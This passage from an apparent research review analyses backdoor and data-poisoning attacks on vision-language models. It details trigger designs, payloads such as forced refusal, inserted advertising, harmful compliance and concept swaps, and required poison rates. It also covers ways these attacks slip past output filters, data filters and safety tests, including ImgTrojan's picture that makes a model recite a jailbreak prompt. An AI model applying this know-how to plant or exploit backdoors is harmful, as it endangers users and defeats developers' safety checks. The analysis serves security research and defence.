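A stronger trigger during training isn't always better either. In the toy case, training with a shift of 2 needs a weight of only 0.5 to reach a score of 1. If the trigger then produces a shift of only 0.5 in use, perhaps because a sticker looks small from a distance, the score is 0.25. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier with 5% of its training set poisoned. They kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time and varied its strength during training. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose, peaked and then declined,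 while accuracy on clean images kept improving. Strongly marked examples are so easy to fit that the model learns them with small weights, which then respond weakly to a weaker trigger.

### What can serve as a trigger?

Attackers have used many kinds of image change as triggers, most of them first developed for attacks on image classifiers. Liang and colleagues tested five existing kinds on OpenFlamingo, using 116 poisoned examples for each. The table shows how well each one worked on COCO captions.

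| Trigger | What the attacker changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small block of pixels | 37.30% |
| Blended picture | The whole image, by laying another picture faintly over it | 30.72% |
| Per-image hidden pattern | The whole image, by hiding a message in faint noise that differs for each picture | 10.36% |
| Sinusoidal signal | The whole image, by adding regular waves of brightness | 0.88% |
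| Frequency pattern | The strength of certain fine or coarse details across the image | 0.78% |

The subtler triggers did worst, as expected from the toy case, but these results cover only one model and one poison rate. Researchers have since designed subtle triggers specifically for vision-language models. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides one in an image's frequency content and tests it on captioning and question answering. *IAG* (2025) adapts the trigger to each input in attacks on visual grounding, the task of locating an object the user describes.

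A trigger can also be a warp, which bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (2021) introduced this trigger against image classifiers because people rarely notice a small, smooth distortion, while networks detect it easily. At first, the networks in that study learned tiny pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself. Any difference that separates triggered images from clean ones can lower the loss, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to use, so an attacker can end up with a backdoor that reacts to something other than the intended trigger.

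Style triggers change the look of the whole picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes one that uses a greyish Instagram filter and another that gives pictures the light of a sunrise. *Gungnir* (2025) uses style to trigger a backdoor in image generators. Encoders like CLIP discard much fine detail, so a change of style might survive encoding better than a faint pattern. But ordinary users also apply filters, and a common one would set off the backdoor by accident.

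### A contradiction as the trigger

The trigger can also be a mismatch between the image and the question. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, trained models to give the payload in these cases. A question about a red curtain triggers the backdoor if the curtain in the photograph is white, but a question about a red bus gets a normal answer if the bus is red. The photograph and the question each look ordinary on their own.

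A readout that scores the image and the question separately and adds the results could not learn this rule. With two colours, red and white, the two matched image-question pairs must each total 0 and the two mismatched pairs must each total 1. But both sets of pairs use the same four scores, so their sums must be equal and cannot be 0 and 2. The model has to combine the image with the words, which a language backbone does all the time. A model that can correctly say there is no red curtain probably already represents the mismatch, so poisoning only has to attach a new answer to it. The frozen encoder is also much less of an obstacle, because it preserves colours and objects.

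Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including LLaVA-1.5, on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. Versions of the attack that create the mismatch by changing a word in the question succeeded at least 99.2% of the time, and versions that edit the picture succeeded 91.0% to 98.6% of the time. With only 50 poisoned examples, changing the object named in the question still worked on Llama 3.2 Vision for 96.0% of items in one dataset and 91.4% in another. These figures are generous because the researchers made several mismatched versions of some items and counted an item as a success if any version produced the payload.

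They also checked that the models had learned to react to the contradiction rather than to the words. With 100 poisoned examples, models with an object-based trigger gave the payload on at most about 1% of matched pairs. Colour-based triggers were less precise. When the attack used edited pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave the payload on 6.8% of matched colour questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 62.2% to 57.8%.

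These numbers may overstate the attack's stealth. People often ask about things that aren't in a picture, and Zhong and colleagues themselves give the example of a colour-blind user who names the wrong colour. Developers also ask about absent objects to test whether their models invent them, and such a test could easily set off the payload.

### Keeping the rest of the caption faithful

Lyu and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls training. They changed the loss to make the model insert a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise accurate caption when the trigger appears in the image. If a photograph of a dog on a beach contains the trigger, the caption should still describe the dog and the beach but also include the attacker's text. They trained only the projector of BLIP-2.

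The ordinary loss can damage the caption because the phrase appears at random positions in the poisoned answers, where it interrupts normal sentences. Models trained this way sometimes wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon", or repeated the phrase. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a term that compares meanings. The backbone represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar ones. For each position, their term takes the cosine similarity between the embedding of the model's predicted token, *ē*, and that of the correct token, *e*:

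$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \operatorname{mean}\big[\cos(\bar{e}_i, e_i)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and the mean covers clean and poisoned examples. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If "dog" is correct, this loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "puppy" or "spoon", but the added term favours "puppy".

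As written, their loss also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because it averages the clean and poisoned examples separately and then adds the two averages. If a tenth of the dataset is poisoned, each poisoned example counts nine times as much as a clean one. Someone who only supplies data would have to add more poisoned examples to get the same effect.

On Flickr8k, a set of photographs with human captions, the inserted word appeared in 97.6% of captions for triggered images. Lyu and colleagues removed the word before scoring the captions, which then had a CIDEr of 116.5, compared with 113.5 for an unpoisoned model on clean images. Without the extra loss term, the word appeared 96.1% of the time and the CIDEr was 112.9. The extra term improved both results, but the ordinary loss alone produced captions about as good as the unpoisoned model's. An attacker who controls only the training data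 could probably come close to this result, given enough poisoned examples.

To test which image tokens the payload depended on, Lyu and colleagues also set all the image tokens to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger. The model still produced the phrase at a high rate, so the reaction needed almost nothing from the rest of the picture. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) also describes a successor, VLOOD, that plants a backdoor without the victim's original training data.

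## What can a triggered assistant be made to do?

The phrase that Lyu and colleagues inserted into captions is only one possible payload. *BackdoorVLM* sorts payloads into five types: refusing to answer, adding text to a correct answer, complying with harmful requests, swapping one concept for another, and describing a different image. These types differ in whom they harm and how easily that person would notice.

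### Five payloads

Suppose someone photographs a medicine bottle and asks how many tablets to take. A sticker on the bottle triggers the backdoor, and the assistant replies that it cannot help. The user can see that something went wrong but would probably blame an overcautious developer, since assistants sometimes refuse harmless questions.

Text added to a correct answer is a little easier to miss. A gardener uploads a picture of a houseplant and asks what it is. The assistant correctly identifies a peace lily, then recommends a particular online shop. Anyone who reads to the end will see the recommendation, but it could pass for an advertisement sold by the developer. Added text is more dangerous in medicine. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) imagine an accurate description of a patient's condition followed by harmful advice about medication.

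With the third payload, the user is usually the attacker. For example, the assistant refuses to explain how to forge a prescription, but gives instructions when the user asks again with a photograph of a lighthouse attached. The user has no reason to complain, so the developer would have to find the problem in the logs.

Concept swaps can be the hardest payload to notice, depending on the concepts. For example, a passenger who cannot see the road might ask whether the traffic light ahead is red, and the assistant might say it is green while describing the rest of the junction accurately. The passenger could not detect the mistake without someone else looking at the light. The car-to-banana swap in *BackdoorVLM* is much easier to notice, since it produces sentences like "The banana is stopped at a traffic light." In that paper's tests, concept swaps were also the hardest of the five payloads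 to plant.

Finally, the trigger can make the assistant answer as if it had received a different picture. *BackdoorVLM* uses the Mona Lisa as the substitute. If a landlord uploads a photograph of a kitchen that contains the trigger and asks how many chairs there are, the assistant replies that it sees no chairs, only a portrait of a woman with folded hands. The landlord would notice the error, but software that files photographs by their descriptions would not.

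Attackers can also aim for persuasive falsehoods, like Shadowcast's praise of junk food, or for harmful actions by a robot or vehicle.

### Small edits to a correct answer

Yuan and colleagues studied swaps and added sentences, with a malicious supplier as the attacker. A trigger meant to change "dog" to "cat" should do nothing when there is no dog in the picture, because mentioning a cat would then look odd. The researchers therefore trained on triggered images with dogs, whose captions mentioned a cat instead, and on triggered images without dogs, whose captions were left correct.

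The attack's loss has three parts. One rewards the attacker's chosen response to triggered images, another rewards ordinary answers to clean images, and the last keeps the vision encoder's and projector's output for clean images close to what it was before the attack. Without the second part, the swap appeared on 90% of clean images and the added sentence on all of them.

Yuan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 captioning images and 100 questions about images. Averaged over five word pairs, the word swap succeeded on 97.4% of captions but only 65.2% of short answers. The success rate for adding a sentence fell further, from 99.6% to 28.2%. They attribute this to the length of the answers, since a long sentence fits less naturally after a reply of a few words. An attacker who tested only on captions would therefore overestimate how well the backdoor works on questions with short answers.

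### How an ordinary picture can unlock harmful answers

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ImgTrojan*, found a way to unlock harmful answers without putting any harmful question or answer in the training data. They started with a public set of images and detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V. They replaced the descriptions of a few images with a jailbreak prompt that people had already used on chatbots, and left the pixels unchanged. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to describe every image in the set, so it learned to write out the jailbreak prompt for the poisoned images.

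The attacker first uploads one of the poisoned pictures and asks for a description, and the model replies with the jailbreak prompt. The attacker then asks the harmful question. The backbone reads the whole conversation before each answer, so the prompt influences its answer much as if the attacker had typed it.

In the two-step attack, the picture makes the model recite a jailbreak prompt, and that text, not the picture itself, gets past the model's safety training. With 92 poisoned images and a jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an opposite version of itself, the attack got harmful answers 83.5% of the time. When the attacker uploaded the picture and asked the harmful question straight away, the rate was 20.3%, about the same as the 21.6% for the original model with no attack.

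Using a whole picture as the trigger also avoids the difficulty that small patches have with a frozen encoder, because the picture's tokens differ from any other photograph's in hundreds of places. Learning a strange caption for one picture is probably not much harder than learning an accurate one. However, the attacker has to keep a copy of that picture.

Services can block known jailbreak prompts that an attacker types, but the picture gets past that filter because it contains no text. A service that also checked the assistant's replies could still catch the prompt when the model writes it out.

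### One poisoned picture in 9,198

In the best-known result, a model fine-tuned on 9,198 images, one of them poisoned, gave harmful answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a model that Tao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same images without poison. The poison rate was about 0.011%, though the paper lists it as 0.0001% because it prints fractions as percentages.

Tao and colleagues' results appear to rest on very few tests. They had two language models judge the answers, ChatGPT and Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. For one poisoned image, the judges' scores were 60.0% and 80.0%, or three and four out of five. For five images, Llama Guard's scores with the two jailbreak prompts they tried were 68.0% and 4.0%, or 17 and 1 out of 25. These scores are consistent with a test of five questions per poisoned image, in which case the headline result would be three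 harmful answers out of five.

That is still unlikely to be luck, since a model that complies 8.8% of the time would give three or more harmful answers to five questions only about 0.6% of the time. But the result covers only one picture and one prompt, and the other prompt did much worse. That prompt, which asks for the answer from a fictional character's point of view, succeeded 28.1% of the time with 92 poisoned images and never with nine or one. Yet it was the better of the two when typed into the original model, succeeding 69.2% of the time against 48.6%. An attacker therefore can't choose a prompt just by testing it as text.

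The measured success rate also depends on the judge. The 92-image attack succeeded 44.6% of the time according to Llama Guard and 83.5% according to ChatGPT. With no attack, the original model gave harmful answers 0.9% of the time according to Llama Guard and 21.6% according to ChatGPT. Under both judges, the role-play prompt worked far better than asking directly. The rates may also be higher than they would be for harmful requests in general, because Tao and colleagues kept only questions that at least one existing attack could already get the model to answer.

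In the poisoned model, the picture worked 83.5% of the time and the same prompt typed as text worked 81.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on the prompt seems to have made the model more responsive to it in any form, with the picture adding little. The researchers instead compared the picture's 83.5% with a 48.6% success rate for the typed prompt, which came from a different model. They were surprised by the gap and suggested that some interaction between images and text was responsible.

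The attack was weaker on other models. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 27.3% of the time after training on nine poisoned images, compared with 10.6% for the original model when asked directly. Qwen-VL-Chat reached 30.1% when 1% of its training data was poisoned, compared with 11.3% for the original. Tao and colleagues suspect that Qwen's conversation format, which marks who wrote each message, helps the model distinguish a user's instruction from its own earlier words.

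An attacker willing to put harmful material in the training data can do better. *BackdoorVLM* paired a fixed picture directly with compliant answers to harmful requests, at a poison rate of about 1%. In triggered tests, LLaVA-1.5 complied 99.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 100.0%. However, the training data then contains harmful questions and answers that even a simple text filter might flag.

### Would anyone spot the poisoned picture?

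In the first of two tests of stealth, Tao and colleagues found that the poisoned model still described other pictures well. With one poisoned image, its CIDEr score was 7.72, compared with 6.91 for the model trained without poison, and its accuracy on questions about images was 44.4%, compared with 43.9%.

They also checked whether the poisoned pairs would pass a common data filter that uses CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption don't match. About 78% passed, but this test used a different version of the poison, in which the jailbreak prompt came before the picture's true description. That version unlocked harmful answers only 17.1% of the time, less often than asking the original model directly. Putting the description first raised the rate to 48.6%. The pairs behind the 83.5% result have only a jailbreak prompt as the caption, so the 78% pass rate is weak evidence about whether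 they would pass the filter, and a person who read one would see that the caption did not describe the picture.

### Several triggers in one model

An attacker can plant several payloads with one poisoned dataset. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) planted up to eight triggers in one round of fine-tuning. The attacker can add training examples and has a copy of the vision encoder, but does not control training. In the main experiment, each of four faint patterns made the model describe a different celebrity, whatever the photograph showed. One pattern, for example, produced a fixed caption about Joe Biden saluting at a veterans' memorial. The attack used 800 poisoned images for each trigger, or 3,200 in total.

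This task is difficult because the model can learn that a trigger is present without learning which one. Wang and colleagues adapted older triggers to the same task and counted how often LLaVA-1.5 named the right celebrity and how often it named one of the other three. The table shows their results on photographs from Flickr30k.

| Trigger | Success with one payload | Right payload out of four | Wrong payload out of four |
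|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal signal | 93.00% | 27.93% | 69.43% |
| Reflection, as if through glass | 97.90% | 48.23% | 50.25% |
| Blended picture | 99.80% | 92.35% | 7.43% |
| VL-Trojan pattern | 99.90% | 92.18% | 7.73% |
| MTAttack pattern | 99.90% | 98.13% | 1.85% |

The sinusoidal triggers did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four celebrities. The model almost always detected the waves but could not tell them apart. This is understandable because Wang and colleagues made all four triggers by shifting the same wave, and different waves might have worked better. VL-Trojan's patterns had a similar weakness. Its method pushes triggered images away from clean ones but does not push different triggers' images away from each other.

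MTAttack optimises all the patterns together so that each produces its own cluster in the encoder's output. For *N* triggers, the main objective is to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(i,i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} e^{s(i,k)}}$$

averaged over many photographs. Here *s*(*i*, *k*) is the similarity between the encoder's output for a photograph with trigger *i* and the centre of cluster *k*, where cluster 0 is for clean images. The expression is small when each triggered image is close to its own cluster's centre and far from all the others. A second term penalises the distance between a triggered image and its centre, which tightens the clusters.

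This objective doesn't involve celebrities, so the attacker can choose the payloads later. When Wang and colleagues kept the four patterns but changed the payloads to road signs, web links or offers of harmful help, the attack still succeeded at least 94.60% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL. The older methods did worse on that model. With four celebrities, VL-Trojan's patterns produced the right one 40.75% of the time and the wrong one 46.20%, compared with 95.55% and 4.25% for MTAttack. Its success rate with eight triggers on LLaVA-1.5 was still 96.83%.

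Before MTAttack, which Wang and colleagues describe as the first multi-target backdoor attack on large vision-language models, Yuan and colleagues had already planted three triggers with separate payloads in LLaVA-1.5. Their logo, watermark and patch each produced the intended swap at least 89% of the time. Yuan and colleagues controlled training, however, and their triggers look nothing alike. MTAttack works through data alone and uses more triggers, which a person would struggle to tell apart.

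### Why a fixed phrase is easy to score and easy to catch

Most of these experiments use a payload with fixed wording. Researchers like this because a program can search for the phrase, so nobody has to judge the answer. For added text, *BackdoorVLM* uses the sentence "Bad model with backdoor injection." An unpoisoned model would hardly ever write this, so the rate without the trigger is 0.0% and any success must come from the backdoor.

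A phrase that never occurs naturally is also easy for a defender to find. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted a filter that uses a separate language model to measure how surprising a text is, and repeatedly deletes words whose removal makes the text much less surprising. The filter reduced the attack success rate of Lyu and colleagues' TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8%, and that of its successor, VLOOD, from 93.2% to 2.9%.

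Another test blends a suspect image with other photographs and compares the model's answers. Answers about a clean image change with the blend, but a backdoored model may keep giving the same fixed output for a triggered one. The test separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two other attacks, including Shadowcast.

A success rate near 100% for a fixed phrase is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the trigger, but not that the attack would survive an output filter. The filter's success doesn't carry over to every payload. A strange sentence in the middle of a caption is easy to detect, but the filter's language model would probably assign a much higher probability to a natural-sounding recommendation for a plant shop, making it harder to catch.

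### A payload that fits the picture

To get past such checks, Tran and Nguyen built a backdoor whose output changes with the image. The attacker chooses a hidden question, and when the trigger is present the model answers that question instead of the user's. They describe a driving assistant that is asked for the closest object and names the second closest, which is the wrong answer but a real object in the scene.

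Their attacker is a malicious supplier who trains two copies of the model. The first learns to answer the hidden question about images that contain the trigger, which is faint random noise. The second is trained on the same images with the user's question and learns to give the first copy's answers. Extra loss terms train it to match the first copy's word probabilities and to attend to the same parts of the image. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than in the data-poisoning attacks above.

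The word filter removed nothing from the answers. The blending test also failed when the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's. It still caught the attack when one question called for a description and the other for a couple of words.

A person can notice a triggered response that evades software. For captioning, the main hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. Someone who asked for a description and got "look through the glass and see the world in a new light" would notice. For questions about images, the hidden question was which colours were most prominent, and "blue and white" is a strange answer to most questions. The driving scenario would be much harder to spot because the user's question and the hidden one both ask for an object.

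Much of the effect also seems to come from the choice of hidden question rather than from the elaborate training. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, the full two-copy method succeeded 73.07% of the time with the small model BLIP, and a simpler attack adapted from BadNets reached 72.66%. The two-copy method helped more with some other hidden questions. In captioning, it beat the next-best attack by as much as 22.82 points when the hidden question asked for the biggest object. An attacker who can only poison data could perhaps come fairly close to the full method's success rate with an easy hidden question, but would struggle to supply half of the training set.

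When the attacker isn't trying to produce a fixed phrase, the success rate depends heavily on how researchers score it. Tran and Nguyen report that their captioning attack on BLIP succeeded 20.42% of the time by one measure and 100% by another. The first measure compares each output with a reference slogan, but two good slogans for the same beach may have little in common. The second uses a language model to check whether the output does what the attacker wanted.

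A success rate based on fixed wording can also miss whether an answer is harmful. For harmful requests, *BackdoorVLM* trains its models to begin compliant answers with "Sure, here is" and counts any answer with that opening as a success, even if the instructions that follow are useless.

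## How reliable are image triggers, and how much poison do they need?

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose a trigger, a payload and an amount of poison that suit it, which makes reported success rates hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM* tests twelve attacks under the same conditions. Its main test fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones (about 1%). Training updates the backbone and projector but not the vision encoder.

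The table shows how often five of the triggers produced each payload, with LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen2.5-VL second. A dash marks a combination that the benchmark did not test.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful compliance | "Car" becomes "banana" | Describes the Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word in the question | 100.0% / 99.9% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.7% / 100.0% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
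| Small patch | 0.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 0.0% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 34.6% | 25.1% / 23.4% | 8.6% / 4.5% |
| Blended picture | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
| One particular whole picture | 99.9% / 94.9% | – | 99.7% / 100.0% | – | 98.9% / 79.1% |

The made-up word worked almost every time, except for the concept swap. The patch hardly worked at all. The blended picture worked well on LLaVA-1.5 but much less well on Qwen2.5-VL, so a trigger's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another. The benchmark doesn't explain the drop, but Qwen2.5-VL has a different vision encoder, which may respond less strongly to the blend than CLIP does.

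The researchers conclude that these models are more sensitive to text than to images. That may be true, but the test also favours text, because a word reaches the backbone directly while an image trigger must first pass through the frozen encoder. The blended picture probably does better than the patch because it alters the whole image. Heatmaps support this, since the model's attention was concentrated on the patch but spread out for the blend, though they cover only two photographs.

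### When a poisoned model looks safer

The patch's 32.3% for harmful compliance is not a partial success, because the original LLaVA-1.5 already complied 35.6% of the time.

Like the blended picture, the whole-picture trigger and all three text triggers in the benchmark made the poisoned model look safer than the original. LLaVA-1.5 poisoned with any of them complied with 0.0% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

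The refusals that the attacker adds to the training set have this effect only if the model can detect the trigger. Otherwise, the refusals and the compliant answers train it in opposite directions, and its behavior ends up somewhere in between, as LLaVA-1.5's did with the patch.

Qwen2.5-VL started from a lower baseline, complying 7.5% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with the patch trigger, it complied 37.2% of the time when the patch was present and 15.4% when it was absent. The patch had a real but weak effect, and the poisoned model was less safe than the original on ordinary pictures. A safety test using ordinary pictures could have caught this failed attack, but it would have missed the successful ones on LLaVA-1.5.

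Weak triggers also leak in the concept swap, producing the false answer on images without the patch. LLaVA-1.5 output "banana" instead of "car" on 17.1% of images with the patch and on 11.2% of images without it. Forced refusal shows no such leak, probably because the refusals are spread over every kind of question and ordinary answers far outnumber them. The swap examples are all about cars, and relatively few ordinary examples are, so the false answer is a much larger share of what the model learns about cars.

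### Text and image triggers together

An attacker might want a backdoor that needs both a word and a patch, because users would rarely set it off by accident. *BackdoorVLM* trained models on examples that contained both triggers, then tested each trigger alone. With the made-up word and the plain patch, LLaVA-1.5 refused 100.0% of the time when given both, 100.0% with the word alone and 0.0% with the patch alone. The image trigger was nearly useless for most payloads on both models. It helped somewhat with the concept swap, where one attack succeeded 36.4% of the time with both triggers and 22.6% with the word alone.

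The word and the patch always appeared together in the poisoned examples, so a model could fit them perfectly by reacting only to the word, without learning the patch. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports the same imbalance in diffusion models, which generate images. It suggests that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights.

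To force the models to use both the word and the patch, the researchers added examples that had only one of them, paired with ordinary answers. The table shows the effect on forced refusal in LLaVA-1.5. The VL-Trojan patch is optimised, based on the method Liang and colleagues developed for frozen encoders.

| Patch used with a trigger word | Extra single-trigger examples | Word alone | Patch alone | Both |
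|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain | Yes | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| VL-Trojan | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |

With the optimised patch, the model learned to require both triggers. With the plain patch, it refused about equally often with or without it, which suggests it could barely detect the patch. Qwen2.5-VL did much better with the plain patch, refusing 93.6% of the time with both triggers and 9.8% with the word alone.

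Despite these results, an optimised patch may still work as the only trigger. The benchmark trained VL-Trojan's patch only alongside a trigger word, whereas Liang and colleagues' image trigger worked on OpenFlamingo without one. The benchmark also describes the method as pulling triggered images towards clean ones, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues did. This is probably a mistake in the description, because LLaVA-1.5 could evidently tell images with and without the patch apart.

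### From 0% to 99%

The researchers then retested three image triggers on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 poisoned examples (about 5%) instead of 200 (about 1%). The table shows the success rates for both amounts.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful compliance | "Car" becomes "banana" | Describes the Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.0% → 99.0% | 0.0% → 98.3% | 32.3% → 99.7% | 17.1% → 71.7% | 0.6% → 65.4% |
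| Sinusoidal signal | 0.0% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 31.0% → 66.1% | 25.1% → 68.3% | 8.6% → 92.3% |
| Blended picture | 97.3% → 99.4% | 93.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 96.4% | 70.2% → 77.8% | 93.8% → 98.1% |

Raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% turned the patch from a complete failure into a nearly perfect trigger for refusals. The 5% results suggest that the sinusoidal signal needed more poison, although the researchers had attributed its poor results at 1% to the models' robustness against this kind of trigger. Their conclusion that every image trigger is highly effective at 5% is too strong. The patch still failed on about a third of images when the payload was a description of the Mona Lisa. The sinusoidal signal's 66.1% rate of harmful compliance also includes some leakage, since that model complied 16.3% of the time without the trigger.

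Small differences in these tables mean little. The benchmark reports the patch at 5% twice, apparently with the same settings, and the two sets of results differ by up to 7 points.

More training on the same poison also made the patch more effective. At a 1% poison rate, its success rate rose quickly over the first few passes through the data. LLaVA-1.5 trained for only two passes in the main test, which partly explains its 0.0% success rate for forced refusal. Training for up to five passes still did not make the patch reliable for payloads that depend on the image's content, and too much training damaged the model's ordinary performance.

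A patch can also work with much less poison. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) backdoored LLaVA-1.5 to test a defence, fine-tuning it on 3,000 question-answering examples. When they poisoned 1% of these (30 examples), a patch produced the attacker's sentence 100% of the time and a blended picture did so 87.5% of the time. At 0.1% (three examples), neither ever worked.

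Zhang and colleagues found 30 poisoned examples to be enough, while 200 were not enough in *BackdoorVLM*, with the same model, the same poison rate and a patch of the same size. Zhang and colleagues always placed the patch in the upper left, trained only the projector and used one kind of task. *BackdoorVLM* placed the patch at random in each image, trained the backbone as well and mixed captions, questions and longer conversations. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time to find out which matters. An attack can still work with random placement, since Lyu reports that TrojVLM did, though with at least 5% poison.

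Many papers use far more poison than a realistic attacker could supply. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning set in their main experiments. At that dose, patches, blended pictures and per-image hidden patterns apparently all succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-VL, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. This shows that the newer model doesn't resist a heavy dose, even at its larger sizes, but it provides little evidence about lighter doses.

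The effect of adding more poison depends on the attack. With CBV, Guo and colleagues reached about 60% attack success on LLaVA-1.5 at a 2% poisoning rate and nearly 80% at 4%. Performance on clean inputs fell as they added more, so they settled on 5%. Tran and Nguyen's question-answering attack gained only 0.2 percentage points in success when they increased the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000.

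### A share or a fixed count?

None of these experiments shows whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. *BackdoorVLM* kept the same 20,000 clean examples and raised the poisoned ones from 200 to 1,000, so both increased together. Zhang and colleagues kept the total at 3,000 examples, so the share and number also changed together. The difference matters a lot to an attacker. For LLaVA-1.5's full training mixture, a 5% share would mean about 35,000 poisoned examples. If only the number mattered, 1,000 might be enough, or 0.15% of the data.

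There is a simple argument for the count. In the toy case of a linear readout, each training step moves the score towards the payload at a speed proportional to π|*d*|², where π is the poison rate and *d* is the trigger's shift in the features. If the dataset has *n* examples, of which *m* = π*n* are poisoned, then *E* passes in batches of *B* examples take *En*/*B* steps. The total progress is proportional to

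$$\pi |d|^2 \cdot \frac{E n}{B} = \frac{|d|^2 E m}{B}$$

The size of the dataset cancels out because more clean data means less poison per step but also more steps. This would explain why extra passes over 200 poisoned examples helped the patch. The argument assumes, however, that clean examples never counteract the reaction to the trigger and that each step changes the weights by a similar amount.

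In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 text models from scratch. The attack worked at every model size with about 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers build an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, that clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of examples refusing harmful requests without the trigger always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

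Even for text, the number of poisoned examples is not the only thing that matters. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and dense batches use up the poisoned examples in fewer steps.

The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an apparent exception. Its attack makes a text model more favourable to a chosen subject, and it worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. Because both mixes are 40% poison, the post concludes that the percentage matters rather than the count. But the result would look the same if the attack's effect had already levelled off by 2,000 poisoned examples, like the plateau that Tran and Nguyen found. A better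 test would keep the 2,000 poisoned examples and add clean data until the attack weakened.

Souly and colleagues used no images, so their result may not carry over to image triggers. A text model receives the same tokens every time it reads a trigger phrase, but a patch produces somewhat different image tokens depending on its position and surroundings. A model may therefore need more examples to learn that they all mean the same thing. Souly and colleagues also note that more complex behaviours may need more data. In *BackdoorVLM*, the concept-swap payload stayed unreliable even with 1,000 examples.

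### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers from prompts that included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote the data. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 others, written without the instruction from prompts with other names, answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

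Their only image experiment used handwritten digits and a small classifier with two hidden layers. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. Every training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The experiment tested whether the patch would also make the network misread those four digits, which were never poisoned in training.

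| Extra clean training data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network read as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 pictures of 0 to 4, without the patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the extra clean pictures of 0 to 4, the network read 83.5% of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7, even with no patch. Every 0 to 4 in its fine-tuning data carried both the patch and the wrong label, so the network could link that label to the digits as easily as to the patch. With the clean pictures included, only the patch predicted the wrong label.

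This result does not fit the simple argument for a fixed count. Every run had the same number of training steps, so adding 9,000 clean digits cut the number of times the network trained on each poisoned digit from about 38 to about 8, yet the backdoor got stronger.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. Given *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

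$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

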